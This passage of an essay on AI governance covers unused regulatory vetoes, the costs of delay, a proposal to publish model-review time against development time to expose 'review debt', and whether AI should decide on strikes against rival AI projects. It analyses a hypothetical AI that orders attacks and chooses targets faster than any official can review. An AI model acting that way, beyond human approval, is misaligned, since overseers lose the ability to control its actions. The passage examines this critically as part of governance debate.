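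A formal veto can also go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A company could likewise send a proposal through five committees in two months without anyone seriously considering refusing it.

### The cost of delay

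Delay can also hurt people. The reader who feared that Critch's process would slow the most careful project distinguished between an act that itself causes less harm and an act after which less harm occurs. In February 2020, American laboratories needed the drug regulator's permission to use their own COVID-19 tests. The rule reduced the risk of faulty tests but also let the virus spread unnoticed. Similarly, an AI laboratory that decides not to attack avoids doing harm itself but does not protect anyone from what its rival builds.

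One careless company can keep the risk high even if the others are careful. If all five companies in the earlier example cut their chance of a mistaken attack to 1%, the chance that at least one attacks falls to about 5%. If only four make that cut and the fifth stays at 10%, the chance is about 14%, most of it from the careless company. Careful companies that slow down may also let the careless one take the lead.

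*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay, accepts that restraint involves tradeoffs that could sometimes count against a particular way of slowing AI. It still concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI when safety requires it, because even limited or temporary success could help a lot.

People have also sometimes been wrong to think they could not wait to act. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike while only the United States had nuclear weapons. No nuclear war followed when that monopoly ended, though luck may have played a part. A quick decision to strike in 1946 could have killed millions of people to prevent a war that never happened.

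### Publishing the time spent on checking

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a way to show whether a company leaves enough time for review. For each new generation of AI, a developer would publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. An independent body would define beforehand what a complete check must cover. The developer would also publish a rule for what it must finish before taking the next major step.

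The proposal is meant to reveal *review debt*, which builds up when a company starts on a new model before it has dealt with important questions about the last one. Suppose a company finishes a model every 40 days and one team needs 60 days to check each. The team finishes checking the first model 60 days after it is ready, but the fifth model 140 days after it is ready. By then, the company has completed three newer models.

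Comparing how long a check takes with how long training takes cannot prove that a company has lost control or that a model is safe. The company could start the building clock late or write its rule so narrowly that it leaves out important questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to eventually keep both clocks and have the power to stop certain steps. For now, they ask companies only to publish, since any company can do that without waiting for its rivals.

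Publishing the figures would let directors know in advance how long a proper check takes, so they could judge whether their lead left time for one. They would also find it harder to call a rushed review normal. Publishing would not make the laboratory's decision faster. The authors think the figures reveal little about a model's abilities, though a rival might still use them to guess when the next model will arrive.

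### Whether AI should decide

A more radical way to shorten the delay is to let an AI system make the decision. On November 25, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, publicly defended human control. Anthropic answered that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

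Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

An AI that could order an attack by itself would reduce decision latency to almost nothing. It would also remove most of the hesitations Bostrom described, along with the people who might refuse to take part. If several companies gave this power to copies of the same model, the copies might all make the same mistake at once.

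Amodei's distinction would be hard to apply to the laboratory's plan. Disabling one named data center is a task, while deciding whether to disable another country's AI projects is much closer to governing. But once an attack began, the defenders might move their models to other computers within minutes. The attacking model would then have to choose new targets faster than any official could review them, so a president who approved the task would also be approving attacks on targets that no person had chosen.
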